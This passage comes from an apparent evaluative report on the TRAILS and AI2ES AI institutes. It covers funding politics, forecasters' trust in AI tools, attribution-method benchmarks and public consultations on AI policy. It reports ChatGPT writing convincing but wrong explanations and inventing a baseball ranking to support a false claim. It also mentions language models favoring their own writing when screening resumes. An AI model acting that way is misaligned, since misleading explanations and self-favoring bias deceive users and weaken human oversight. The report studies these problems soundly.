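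Neither NSF nor TRAILS seems to publish a count of papers from the award. TRAILS has an online library of papers, but it lists them by researchers' membership in the institute and so has the problem just described. TRAILS's *Education* reports that 38 students presented 45 posters at the institute's events in 2024–2025. TRAILS's *Outreach* reports that 450 people from 192 organizations attended its first conference, in February 2024. These figures measure activity and are little help in judging the research.

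### Political pressure since 2025

In October 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, compiled a list of 3,483 NSF projects he considered questionable, according to The New York Times (2025). NSF published new priorities on April 18, 2025, under the Trump administration. By the end of that week it had terminated more than 400 grants, including many on Cruz's list, according to *Washington Update*, a newsletter from FASEB, a federation of biology societies.

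Under NSF's *Updates on priorities* (2025), efforts to widen participation in science "must aim to create opportunities for all Americans everywhere" and must not favor some groups over others. These rules applied to both existing and new awards, and NSF gave the same answer when asked about research centers. The terminated awards included work on diversity, equity and inclusion, on environmental justice, and on misinformation. Researchers could not appeal the terminations to NSF.

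TRAILS looked vulnerable because its award abstract promised a special focus on "historically marginalized and minoritized groups". Its second seed round also included Reyna and Broniatowski's study of false health information and a project on educational disparities related to race. However, NSF's rule on misinformation excluded research aimed at combating it only if the research could be used to infringe Americans' protected speech. A study of how people interpret a chatbot's bad medical advice does not obviously meet that condition.

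NSF did not end the TRAILS award. HigherGov still listed it as ongoing in September 2025, and TRAILS has since announced the Broader Impact Awards and a fourth seed round. NSF's attempt to cap universities' overhead charges at 15% would not have affected the award, because the cap applied only to awards from May 5, 2025, onward. A federal court also struck down the policy.

The clearest change is in how TRAILS describes itself. In January 2024, its stated mission was to base AI on ethics, human rights and participation from communities "whose voices have previously been marginalized". By July 2025, it was writing about "human rights and human flourishing", along with innovation and competitiveness. A later version of the TRAILS home page at George Washington University drops the phrase about marginalized voices and adds a goal of equal opportunities "for all Americans to shape and benefit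 from AI".

That wording is so close to NSF's that TRAILS probably adopted it to comply with the new rules, though TRAILS does not seem to have given a reason. The change was incomplete. An undated copy of the TRAILS home page at Maryland still has the old phrase, and the 2026 awards include a project called "AI for Inclusion and Access".

The research may have changed too, but this is harder to establish. Of the five seed grants from fall 2024, one was about misinformation and one was about racial disparities. None of the 12 from 2025 and 2026 has either as its stated subject. Researchers may have avoided these subjects, or TRAILS may have rejected such proposals, but with so few grants the difference could easily be chance. The smaller sums are not good evidence of political pressure, because the largest drop, from $1.5 million to $685,000, came in 2024, before NSF changed its priorities.

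There is no clear sign that NIST, the other federal funder, has changed what it wants from TRAILS. TRAILS's *Research* has the newer wording about all Americans but still lists safety, fairness and accountability among subjects for joint work with NIST. Congress has a different emphasis. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* presents AI research at NSF and NIST as a way to make the United States more competitive.

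NSF's budget for 2027 is still undecided. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that Senate appropriators proposed a modest increase while their House counterparts backed a 20% cut. Stopgap funding runs out on December 11, 2026. A 20% cut to NSF would not automatically take 20% from TRAILS, because NSF had already committed all but about $2.8 million of the announced award by September 2025. If NSF terminated the award, however, it would reimburse costs only up to the termination date, and the university would lose the rest.

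## When do people rely on AI correctly, and do explanations help?

People rely on AI best when they can check it themselves, for example through long experience with a forecasting tool or by reading the source text. The AI's own explanations are a weaker safeguard. In the main TRAILS experiment on the subject, explanations raised average accuracy, but people who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help.

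The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following an AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A driver relies appropriately on a navigation app by following its directions but stopping when the route leads into a lake. AI2ES mostly studied how professionals come to trust a tool, while TRAILS mostly studied what people do with an AI's answers.

### What forecasters want to know

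*Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (Cains, Wirz and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews conducted for AI2ES with 16 National Weather Service forecasters, each from a different office, who had a median of 16 years at the service. The interviews took place online between October 2021 and May 2022 and lasted about an hour and a half. Each forecaster examined an experimental AI tool for the first time. Seven saw a tool that predicts the probability of severe hail, and nine saw one that predicts what form a storm will take, such as a supercell, a rotating storm that can bring large hail and tornadoes. Members of the research team had built both tools but did not help collect or analyze the interview data.

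The forecasters read a slide of basic background and rated the tool's trustworthiness from 0 to 10. They then read six virtual sticky notes, each about one aspect of the tool, decided whether each one raised or lowered their opinion, and rated the tool again. The first ratings ran from 2 to 8, and three forecasters declined to give one because they knew too little. The final ratings ran from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher.

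Statistics on how well the tool had predicted past weather improved 14 of the 16 participants' opinions of the tool they saw. Details of the AI technique improved the opinions of 13. Information about the developers improved the opinions of 11, partly because the teams included people with forecasting experience. All nine who saw the storm tool thought better of it after exploring its output on an interactive website.

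The most divisive sticky note was also about the storm tool. The developers had trained the tool on output from one weather model and then applied it to output from another. After seeing the results, four forecasters had a higher opinion of the tool, three had the same opinion, and two had a lower one. Those two had good reason to be cautious, because AI often performs worse on data unlike its training data.

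Even after the second rating, forecasters were not ready to use the tools. One forecaster's rating rose from 2 to 8, but they still wanted "my own personal experience" before trusting the tool further. Forecasters described building up knowledge of which models do well in which weather. Cains and colleagues conclude that trust develops in three overlapping phases, which are a first look, further study away from live forecasting, and experience with the tool in real weather. They recommend involving forecasters from the start of development, much as TRAILS does with the public.

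Nearly every piece of information raised the ratings, perhaps because the forecasters recognized that both tools were good, or perhaps because any detailed and professional description would have had the same effect. Cains and colleagues did not test this by showing some forecasters a seriously flawed tool to see whether its ratings fell. Their interviews are therefore good evidence of what forecasters ask for, but weak evidence of how well they judge a tool.

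The team also tested whether the label "AI" matters. Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024), in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML*, added 13 interviews about a tool for predicting coastal fog, bringing the total to 29. They randomly assigned forecasters to one of two interview versions. In the version given to 12 forecasters, the interviewers called the tool only "new guidance" until near the end. When they learned that it was AI, none of the 12 said they thought less of it. Several did not care as long as a tool performed well. One forecaster said they would assume a machine-learning tool was better, but admitted this "probably wouldn't be the right way to think about it". Wirz and colleagues warn that forecasters hostile to AI may have declined to take part or not voiced their hostility.

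### Is trustworthiness a property or an opinion?

Drawing on research on trust, Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2025) of the AI2ES team argue in *(Re)Conceptualizing trustworthy AI* that developers cannot guarantee trustworthiness or build it entirely into a system. They call trustworthiness "perceptual" in practice because each user decides whether and when to trust an output, even if the system meets every official standard. They add that it depends on context, such as how much time the user has and how much is at stake.

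Whether a model is reliable enough depends on the decision it is used for. A hail model might be reliable enough for deciding whether to move a car into the garage but not for deciding whether to cancel a festival. The answer in each case depends on the model's error rate and how much harm a mistake would do, and someone could measure both without asking how the user feels.

The claim about perception is more contentious. It is a useful reminder that forecasters will ignore an excellent tool if they do not trust it. As a definition, though, it does not distinguish a safe elevator from one that passengers only believe is safe. A talk by McGovern (2025), the institute's director, avoids this problem with a more modest conclusion. She recommends working on both the AI and the people who might trust it, because this is more likely to produce AI that people find trustworthy and use.

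AI2ES researchers had already debated the issue at a workshop in August 2022. The resulting research agenda, *Trust and trustworthy artificial intelligence* by Bostrom, Demuth and colleagues, describes a dispute over whether people can "calibrate" trust, meaning match it to how trustworthy a system is. Supporters of calibration want standards for accuracy, privacy and bias so that they can judge whether a person's trust is too high or too low. Opponents reply that trust is partly emotional and depends on the user's goals, so performance standards alone cannot determine whether it is appropriate. The agenda calls for "close scrutiny and empirical evaluation" of attempts to calibrate trust.

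Some of the disagreement may be about what "trust" means. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a theory in which trust means accepting a risk because another party seems to share one's intentions or values, while confidence is a belief, based on experience, that things will go as expected. A forecaster's attitude to a hail model looks more like confidence. *The epistemologies of trust*, a paper from George Washington University, traces the lack of an agreed definition to four worldviews, in which trust is mainly a matter of measurement, social relationships, power, or everyday checking.

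### Testing explanations against a known answer

Many forecasters wanted to know how a tool arrives at its output. For a neural network, which may combine thousands of numbers in complicated ways, researchers often use an "attribution method", which produces a heatmap of how much each part of the input contributed to the result. But researchers can't easily tell whether the heatmap is right. If a method highlights a cat's ears in a photograph that a network labeled "cat", the explanation looks sensible, but the network may have used something else.

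Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021) got around this in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* by inventing a climate problem whose true explanation they knew in advance. The work is only partly an AI2ES result, because its main funding came from another NSF grant and only Ebert-Uphoff acknowledged the AI2ES award.

1. They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature. Each map has 458 points, and the number at each point is the anomaly, or how much warmer or colder the water is than usual. The patterns imitate those in real observations.
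2. They calculated a result for each map, standing for something like the climate of a region, with a function of their own:

   F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

The result for each map, F, is the sum of the contributions Cᵢ(xᵢ), where xᵢ is the anomaly at point i and Cᵢ is a bent line that converts it into a contribution, so the true contribution of every point is known exactly. Researchers trained a neural network on 900,000 maps and their results without giving it F. On the remaining 100,000 maps, the network explained slightly more than 99% of the variation in the results, compared with 65% for a simple linear model, so it had learned something very close to F. The researchers then ran eight attribution methods on the network and scored each heatmap by its correlation with the true contributions, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

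| Method | How it scores each point | Average correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope: how fast the output changes with the anomaly | Almost 0 |
| Smooth Gradient | Average slope over slightly altered copies of the map | Almost 0 |
| Input × Gradient | Slope times the anomaly | About 0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | Anomaly times the average slope between zero and the anomaly | About 0.8 |
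| Occlusion-1 | Change in output after resetting the anomaly to zero | About 0.8 |
| LRP-z | Share of the output, traced back layer by layer | About 0.8 |
| LRP-α1β0 | As LRP-z, but using only positive signals | Lower than LRP-z; confuses signs |
| Deep Taylor | A similar trace backward | Similar to LRP-α1β0; no result for negative outputs |

A small example shows why the first two methods failed. Suppose the contribution of one point is twice its anomaly, and the water there is one degree colder than usual. The true contribution is 2 × (−1) = −2, but the slope is +2, so Gradient gives this point the wrong sign. Multiplying the slope by the anomaly gives the correct value, −2. The slope measures how the result would change if the water warmed a little, rather than what the water contributed to this result.

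LRP-α1β0 and Deep Taylor failed in a less noticeable way. They found many of the important regions but gave every region the same sign as the final output. On one map, both methods marked the whole Atlantic as pushing the result up when it was pushing it down. A scientist who believed such a map would misread the direction of the effect. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes a second benchmark, for networks that recognize shapes in images, that also tests whether methods can separate positive from negative contributions.

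The results also show that checking one explanation against another can mislead. Gradient and Smooth Gradient agreed but were both wrong. The four successful methods are closely related mathematically, and two of them, Input × Gradient and LRP-z, are identical for the type of network in this study.

The benchmark uses a plain sum, in which the effect of one patch of ocean never depends on another. In the real climate it often does, so a score of 0.8 may be optimistic for real problems. The network was also not a perfect copy of F, so some of the shortfall from 1 may be due to the network and not the methods, but neither limitation explains why some methods scored almost zero.

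### Fact-checking with ChatGPT

The benchmark can show that a heatmap is accurate, but not that it helps people make better decisions. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations in ordinary English do. The team includes Hal Daumé III, the director of TRAILS, and Jordan Boyd-Graber, and acknowledges support "in part" from the institute's award. The team generated the explanations in July and August 2023, within three months of the award's start, so TRAILS may have joined a project already under way.

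They recruited 80 people online and gave each one 20 claims to judge as true or false. Half of the claims were true. One, for example, was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. All of the claims came from a collection whose writers had tried to fool readers, so they were harder than most. The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 16:

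- The baseline group saw only the claim.
- The retrieval group also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, chosen by a search program.
- The explanation group saw a short paragraph in which ChatGPT, running the model GPT-3.5, gave its verdict and reasons.
- The contrastive group saw two paragraphs by ChatGPT, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false.
- The combined group saw both the passages and the ordinary explanation.

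ChatGPT worked from the same ten passages and reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. Without the passages, it managed only 59.5%.

Participants in the baseline group were right 59% of the time. Accuracy was 73% with passages and 74% with ChatGPT's explanations, a difference too small to be meaningful. But participants took about 1 minute per claim with explanations, compared with 2.5 minutes with passages. On these averages alone, ChatGPT looks like the better tool.

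The results look different after sorting the claims by whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation gave the right verdict:

| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, readers accepted 65% of the wrong verdicts, so they did worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they do not seem to have become suspicious and looked more closely. Many said that the explanation was convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they believed ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

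If ChatGPT is right on 78 of 100 claims and wrong on 22, people without help would judge about 48 of the 78 and 11 of the 22 correctly, for a total of 59. With ChatGPT's explanations, they would judge 68 of the 78 but only 8 of the 22 correctly, for a total of 76. The total rises because ChatGPT is usually right, so the 20 correct answers people gain outnumber the 3 they lose by catching fewer of its mistakes.

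With passages, readers would reach almost the same total, getting about 62 of the 78 right and 12 of the 22. They would miss more of the easy gains than readers of explanations, but catch about 50% more mistakes. If one uncaught mistake does far more harm than one missed gain, as it might in medicine, passages are the better aid despite the extra time.

Si and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to show participants ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim. This raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the rest. Participants now had to choose between the two arguments, and ChatGPT could argue well for a false claim. For example, it supported the claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins by inventing that rank, when he was fifth. Weighting the 56% and 73% by how often ChatGPT was right gives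 an overall accuracy of about 69%, which is lower than that of the group given ordinary explanations.

Showing the passages and the explanation together did less to prevent errors. Accuracy was 43% on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, not a statistically significant improvement over explanations alone. People did spend time on the passages, taking 2.7 minutes per claim. With the same weighting, this group's overall accuracy is about 77%, the highest of the five, but Si and colleagues found no significant advantage over passages alone.

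Each group judged only about 70 claims on which ChatGPT was wrong, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Participants also could not look anything up, which they could do at home. But the gap between 87% and 35% is large enough that the main finding does not depend on the exact numbers.

### Experts with AI teammates

A later TRAILS study, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), found nearly the opposite problem. Gor, Sung and colleagues, again including Boyd-Graber, ran two trivia tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams. Before each round, a team picked two AI teammates from 16 agents, which contestants in an open competition had built from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents' accuracy on the questions ranged from 30% to 80%.

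The game separated two decisions that most studies examine one at a time. In the first type of question, any player or AI could interrupt with an answer, but a wrong one could cost points. Teams had to decide in advance whether to let an AI answer on its own or "mute" it for the rest of the game. Given a clue about a large-headed man in a multicolored top hat, one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately muted the AI.

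Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on. Those eight achieved 79% of the gain that muting could have brought if they had known every answer in advance. But 73% of the muting decisions came too late, after the AI might already have lost points. The ninth team, a strong one, muted too readily and lost useful answers.

In the second type of question, the humans agreed on an answer, saw their AIs' suggestions with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Teams did better with AI than either humans or AIs did alone. They failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and switched from a correct answer to a wrong suggestion in 1.7%. Under-reliance was therefore the more common error, although both rates were low.

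Teams did worst when an AI teammate agreed with the humans' wrong first answer. The agreement made teams more sure of their mistake, and under-reliance rose to 64.5%. Confidence scores did not help much. Asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, while another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. When humans and AIs disagreed, choosing an answer by the AI's confidence was hardly better than chance.

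Explanations that cited specific clues from the question did help, leading teams to abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But players tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or looked similar to the question, whereas coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right. Quotations had also misled Si and colleagues' participants, so even experts may judge an explanation partly by its appearance. The players improved with practice, and the share of wrong final answers fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds.

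The two TRAILS studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison. The trivia players were experts, had prizes or pride at stake, saw the same AIs repeatedly, and had to commit to an answer before seeing any suggestion. Each of these could reduce over-reliance. The fact-checkers often knew nothing about the subject, so they had little to go on except the explanation.

### Do stronger models change the result?

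GPT-3.5 is now a very old model. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati ran a similar experiment at Arizona State University with DeepSeek R1, a later model that writes out long reasoning before it answers (*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, 2026). They gave 125 high school graduates, in five groups of 25, eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, chosen so that the AI was right on half. Participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

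The figures for wrong answers below follow from the accuracy rates that Palod and colleagues report:

| What participants saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The AI's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Explanation in favor of the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

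The pattern resembles the one from 2023. Compared with no explanation, a one-sided explanation made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, whereas arguments for and against made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Palod and colleagues call reasoning and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative", which is slightly too harsh, because the explanations in favor of an answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by only 5. They also define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and by that measure the group with no explanation did worst, at 47%.

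The experiment therefore supports the TRAILS finding on persuasion but does not show that explanations leave people worse off overall. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of five or six points could be due to chance. Palod and colleagues also cite Kim and colleagues, who found that explanations from language models increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Showing sources reduced reliance on the incorrect ones, which fits the relatively good results for Wikipedia passages in the TRAILS experiment.

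Better models could change the choice of aid even if people behave exactly as they did in 2023. If a model is right with probability p, the average accuracy of people who read its explanations is

0.87p + 0.35(1 − p),

and for people who read the passages it is

0.79p + 0.54(1 − p).

Readers do better with passages than with explanations if the model is right less than about 70% of the time, and better with explanations if it is right more often than that. With a model that is right 95% of the time, readers of explanations would average 84% accuracy and readers of passages 78%.

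But people would still accept 65% of the wrong explanations. They might accept even more, because a stronger model's mistakes are probably harder to spot. In the 2023 experiment, self-contradiction accounted for 41% of participants' reasons for rejecting wrong explanations, and newer models contradict themselves less often. A higher average can therefore hide the fact that people still miss many of the AI's mistakes, which are the cases where they are supposed to be the safeguard. This is also a problem for human oversight of more advanced AI.

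Average accuracy alone is also a poor measure of reliance, because it doesn't show whether people used good judgment or none. In the 2023 experiment, someone who always agreed with ChatGPT would have scored 78%, while people who read its explanations and tried to think for themselves averaged 74%. When an AI is more accurate than its users, accepting all its answers can produce a higher score than checking them poorly.

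### Why trust scores do not measure trustworthiness

Surveys that ask people how much they trust a system are cheap and easy to run, but the ratings can change when the system doesn't. The AI2ES forecaster whose rating rose from 2 to 8 had learned more about the hail model, which was the same both times. Developers could also make a model worse, and its ratings would not fall until users noticed.

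People's ratings can also fail to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. An explanation is unfaithful if it does not reflect how the model reached its answer, like the heatmaps with the wrong signs. According to Palod and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues found that people who saw explanations in isolation rated unfaithful ones as highly as genuine ones. People's confidence is no better a guide to whether they are right. When the fact-checkers in the 2023 experiment had an aid, they reported being fairly confident even in their wrong answers.

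Measuring what people do is an improvement, but it requires at least two measures, how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. An intervention that makes people suspicious of all advice will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. According to Palod and colleagues, Bo and colleagues tested several interventions for advice from language models and found that the interventions reduced over-reliance without improving appropriate reliance.

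These two numbers describe a system and its users together, so trustworthiness also has to be measured in the system itself, by its error rates under the conditions in which people will use it. Forecasters can measure error rates because they can see whether the hail fell, and Si and colleagues could because they knew which claims were true. Measuring them is much harder when nobody can check the answer, as with a forecast of the climate in 2100 or a long piece of reasoning that no human expert can follow.

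## What did TRAILS find about participation and accountability?

TRAILS's best-supported finding on participation is that few people respond when governments ask the public about AI policy, and officials rarely explain what they did with the answers. The institute also expects that involving the people whom AI affects will make the systems more trustworthy, but there is much less evidence for that.

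### The hypothesis

Participatory design happens while a team is building a system. For example, students and teachers might try early versions of a school district's homework chatbot and help decide what counts as a good answer. Participatory governance concerns the rules for AI, and citizens might take part by commenting on a draft policy or sitting on a panel that advises a regulator. TRAILS hopes that AI will "earn the public's trust through broader participation" of both kinds.

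According to the award's abstract, the communities that AI harms most have no part in developing it, and including them should bring out their concerns and improve researchers' understanding of the risks. By the abstract's reasoning, people will otherwise distrust AI and adopt it more slowly.

This argument contains two claims. One is that participation improves the system, as when a wheelchair user notices a fault in a route planner that its engineers missed. The other is that people accept a system more readily if they had a say in it. The second claim could be true even of a bad system, in which case participation would increase trust without making the system more trustworthy.

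### Do governments listen?

Susan Ariel Aaronson, who leads the participatory governance strand, has written three papers on public consultations about AI. In each she asks the same five questions. How and when did the government engage its citizens? What did it give them to read? Did it try to reach a broad cross-section of people? Who took part? Did it show that it used what they said? She then places the government on a scale adapted from one by the International Association for Public Participation, a professional body for people who run consultations:

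1. Inform: the government gives people background information before it publishes the policy.
2. Consult: it asks for comments, including from people who belong to no organized group.
3. Acknowledge: it acknowledges the comments.
4. Respond: it explains how the comments influenced the final policy.
5. Involve: it works directly with the public throughout.
6. Collaborate: it sets the initial direction together with the public and shows that its decisions reflect their concerns.
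7. Empower: it leaves the final decision to the public.

Aaronson and Zable (2023), in *Missing Persons*, applied the scale to national AI strategies. Their data stop in October 2022, eight months before the TRAILS award began, so the paper is better seen as background to the institute's work than as its product. Of the 69 governments they examined (68 countries and the European Union), 43 had an AI strategy. Only 18 had tried to engage their citizens in developing it, and 13 had openly invited comments.

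Aaronson and Zable credit four governments with showing that comments shaped the final text: Chile, Germany, the United States and Uruguay. Three would be a safer count, because Germany took comments only from organizations and did not explicitly say how it used them. Aaronson and Zable inferred an influence from how much space the German strategy gives the comments.

India, Indonesia, Jordan and Peru asked for comments only after they had written and released their strategies. Turnout was low in most countries, with 28 comments in Uruguay, 46 in the United States and 51 in Norway, though France received 2,407 contributions. Chile was the only country to reach the "involve" level, and none went higher. Chilean officials started with a small group of experts and brought in more people through a preliminary outline, webinars, regional workshops and a formal consultation. They then added objectives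 and strategies, including some on regulating personal data.

*Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025) examined a single consultation. In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on technology policy, asked for comments on AI models with openly available weights. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model responds, and anyone who downloads them can run the model and alter it. NTIA asked 52 questions and gave people about five weeks to reply. It received 326 distinct comments, including 241 from individuals, 81 of whom were anonymous. Most people answered only one or two of the questions, and very few wrote as consumers.

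Aaronson found that NTIA's final report barely referred to the comments. She arranged to interview NTIA staff about this, but the agency canceled. TRAILS probably supported her work, since the paper is in NSF's public repository of research papers and her biography in its opening pages mentions TRAILS. This is weaker evidence than an acknowledgment, and the opening pages give no award number.

The third paper, *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025), does acknowledge the TRAILS award. It compares the NTIA consultation with one in Australia and one in Colombia. The population figures in the table are approximate.

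| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models with open weights | Responsible AI | Roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI |
| Comment period | February 20 to March 27, 2024 | June 1 to August 4, 2023 | January 29 to February 6, 2024 |
| Written responses | 326 | 510 | 73 |
| One response per | 1 million people | 50,000 people | 700,000 people |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Individuals (36% of published responses) | Academics (58%) |
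| Meetings with the public | None found | One virtual town hall, 11 roundtables | None found |
| What officials did next | Published a report with little on the comments | Published an interim response that discussed specific comments | Published the final roadmap six days later |

Colombia's ministry of science released its draft roadmap two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the announcement, and one respondent had trouble finding it. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its technical team had analyzed the comments and incorporated the relevant ones, but the final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content, with no changes marked.

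Australia did the most to reach people, and its public may also have been unusually interested. During the consultation, an official inquiry reported on Robodebt, a government program that had unlawfully used automated calculations to demand money back from welfare recipients. After the consultation, the government set up a temporary group of experts to work on guardrails for AI and explained how comments had influenced this decision.

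Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless gave all three governments the same rating, finding that each had informed, consulted and acknowledged its citizens but that none was "responsive". This seems too harsh on Australia, which met the 2023 paper's definition of "responsive" by explaining what influence the comments had. The newer paper uses a harder test, which requires a government to change its policies because of the comments.

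The ratings also depend on what governments write down. Officials can adopt an idea without saying where they got it, or thank the public for an idea officials already had. Most people who commented to NTIA supported open models, and NTIA later concluded that such models bring many benefits. The comments may have persuaded the agency, or it may have agreed with them from the start. Either way, the missing explanation is a failure of accountability, because commenters cannot tell whether anyone considered their arguments.

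Aaronson argues that poor consultations waste a chance to build trust, but none of the three studies measured people's trust before and after a consultation. Aaronson and Moreno cite a survey by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, in which only 32% of people thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. The survey shows that people's expectations are low, but it doesn't show that better consultations would raise them.

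### Who speaks for the public?

A common objection to participation is that it can be token or unrepresentative. Asking for comments on a finished strategy is a fairly clear case of tokenism. Unrepresentative participation is harder to fix, because it remains a problem even when officials mean well. As the economist Mancur Olson argued, most citizens save their limited time for the few issues they care about most. An open invitation therefore attracts people with a direct stake, and government already listens to many of them.

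Most commenters in the NTIA consultation favored open models, but Aaronson cites a 2023 online poll of 1,128 people in which only 23% supported "open sourcing powerful AI models" and 47% opposed it. The question mentioned that bad actors might use such models to build biological weapons, which may have reduced support. Even so, if NTIA had done what most commenters wanted, it might have chosen a policy that more people opposed than supported.

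Aaronson and Moreno make eight recommendations, several meant to bring in more people. They suggest advertising consultations through celebrities and other trusted voices, explaining AI in videos and plain language, holding regular online town halls, and making sure underrepresented groups take part. These steps would probably produce more comments from a wider range of people, but participants would still be volunteers.

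Citizens' assemblies deal with self-selection more directly. The organizers invite a random sample of the public to question experts, discuss the issue and give their conclusions. In 2023 Baobao Zhang, a professor at Syracuse University, convened a national assembly online, using foundation money to pay 40 participants. They considered AI in connection with health records, government records, browsing histories and facial recognition. In *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, Zhang (2024) presents the assembly as an alternative to leaving the decisions to powerful people behind closed doors.

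Forty people can learn a subject and discuss it in depth, which few of NTIA's commenters had the chance to do. But a group that size is too small to measure national opinion, because a random sample of forty has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The US government was not involved, so no agency had to respond to what the group said.

Meta, which owns Facebook, has shown that much larger groups can deliberate. With Stanford University, it brought together nearly 6,000 users from 32 countries for a weekend to discuss 56 proposals on bullying and harassment. A control group of similar size answered the same questionnaires without joining the discussions, so the organizers could see how deliberation changed people's views. This largely resolves the concern about group size, but a company that runs such a forum can still ignore the result.

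There is also disagreement about whom to include. Aaronson reports that Sieber and colleagues found no clear definition of who should take part in such deliberations, or whether they do so as citizens or as stakeholders. Suppose a state wants software to advise judges on bail. Every resident has an interest in safe streets and fair courts, but defendants have the most to lose, and a random sample of 40 residents might not include anyone who has ever been a defendant. A representative sample makes sense for deciding whether to use the software at all. To find its faults, it would be better to recruit people who have been through the bail system, as participatory design tries to do.

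### Does participation change how a system behaves?

The most direct test that Aaronson describes was run outside TRAILS, by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that develops new ways to govern technology. They asked a group of Americans, chosen to be representative by income, location, age and gender, to draft a "constitution" for Anthropic's model Claude. A constitution is a set of written principles that developers use in training to shape a model's answers. They then compared a model trained on the public's constitution with one trained on a constitution by Anthropic's researchers. Siddarth, Huang and Tang, whose account Aaronson quotes, report that the public's model was "less biased across the board" and just as capable at core tasks.

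Public participation can therefore change a system's behavior, in this case apparently for the better. It is less clear how much the participation itself mattered, because Anthropic's researchers could have written the same principles if they had thought of them, and the model would presumably have turned out the same. Participation helps in this way when it supplies something the experts lack. Lower bias is only one part of trustworthiness, and the result does not show that the public's model was more robust or more honest. How to combine the wishes of people who disagree is a harder question, which belongs to research on alignment.

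Participation can also change how developers test a system. At the TRAILS conference in March 2026, the Google researcher Michael Madaio described one such project, according to GW Today's *Researchers at the Heart of AI Look to the Future* (2026). He was concerned that people who evaluate AI-generated images may not know enough about the cultures shown in them. An evaluator might approve a picture because it has the right landmark, and miss that the clothes come from somewhere else. Madaio and his colleagues held community workshops in three South Asian countries to define a good result, and developed five evaluation metrics. Such metrics can expose faults that a general accuracy score misses, but they improve a model only if its developer acts on the results.

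People outside the field may also have different priorities. In assemblies that the Collective Intelligence Project organized with OpenAI, many participants worried more about losing skills and autonomy than about AI safety. A developer who listened to them might study whether users become dependent on a chatbot, but might also give less attention to dangers that the public finds remote.

Aaronson also reports that members of AI assemblies generally come away understanding AI and feeling heard. Their reaction to the assembly is not evidence of whether any AI system deserves their trust. In a TRAILS project from the August 2026 seed round, students at Morgan State University will help faculty and public health professionals design a certificate in responsible AI, and the researchers will study how this kind of learning affects the students' trust in AI and their knowledge of it.

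Researchers could test the two claims in the TRAILS hypothesis separately. They could give everyone the same model and tell only half of them that the public helped design it, so that any difference in trust would come from what people were told. They could also compare models built with and without public input, without telling the people scoring the answers which model produced them, to see whether participation improved the system.

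### Have governments or companies used the research?

Aaronson's recommendations are for governments, but it is unclear whether any government has adopted them. NTIA refused to discuss its consultation with her, which was not encouraging. Madaio's talk shows that at least some researchers at Google use participatory methods, but the project was Google's own, so it is not evidence that Google took the idea from TRAILS.

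Some of the publicity about TRAILS concerns work that the institute may not have funded. TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds* describes research by Jiannan Xu, a doctoral student affiliated with the institute, on whether language models that screen resumes favor their own writing. The *New York Post* and *Business Insider* covered the research. Xu, Li and Jiang presented a version of it, *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, at a 2025 conference on AI ethics. That version does not acknowledge TRAILS or its award, so this report does not count the findings as a result of the institute.

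The TRAILS project most directly aimed at government practice is its 2026 study of local officials in Maryland and Washington, D.C. TRAILS says the researchers will examine how officials define trustworthy AI, how they include the public in decisions about using it, and what difficulties they have with accountability. The team plans to turn the case studies into practical guidance for cities and counties across the country.

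## How far did TRAILS research reach the robustness of language models?

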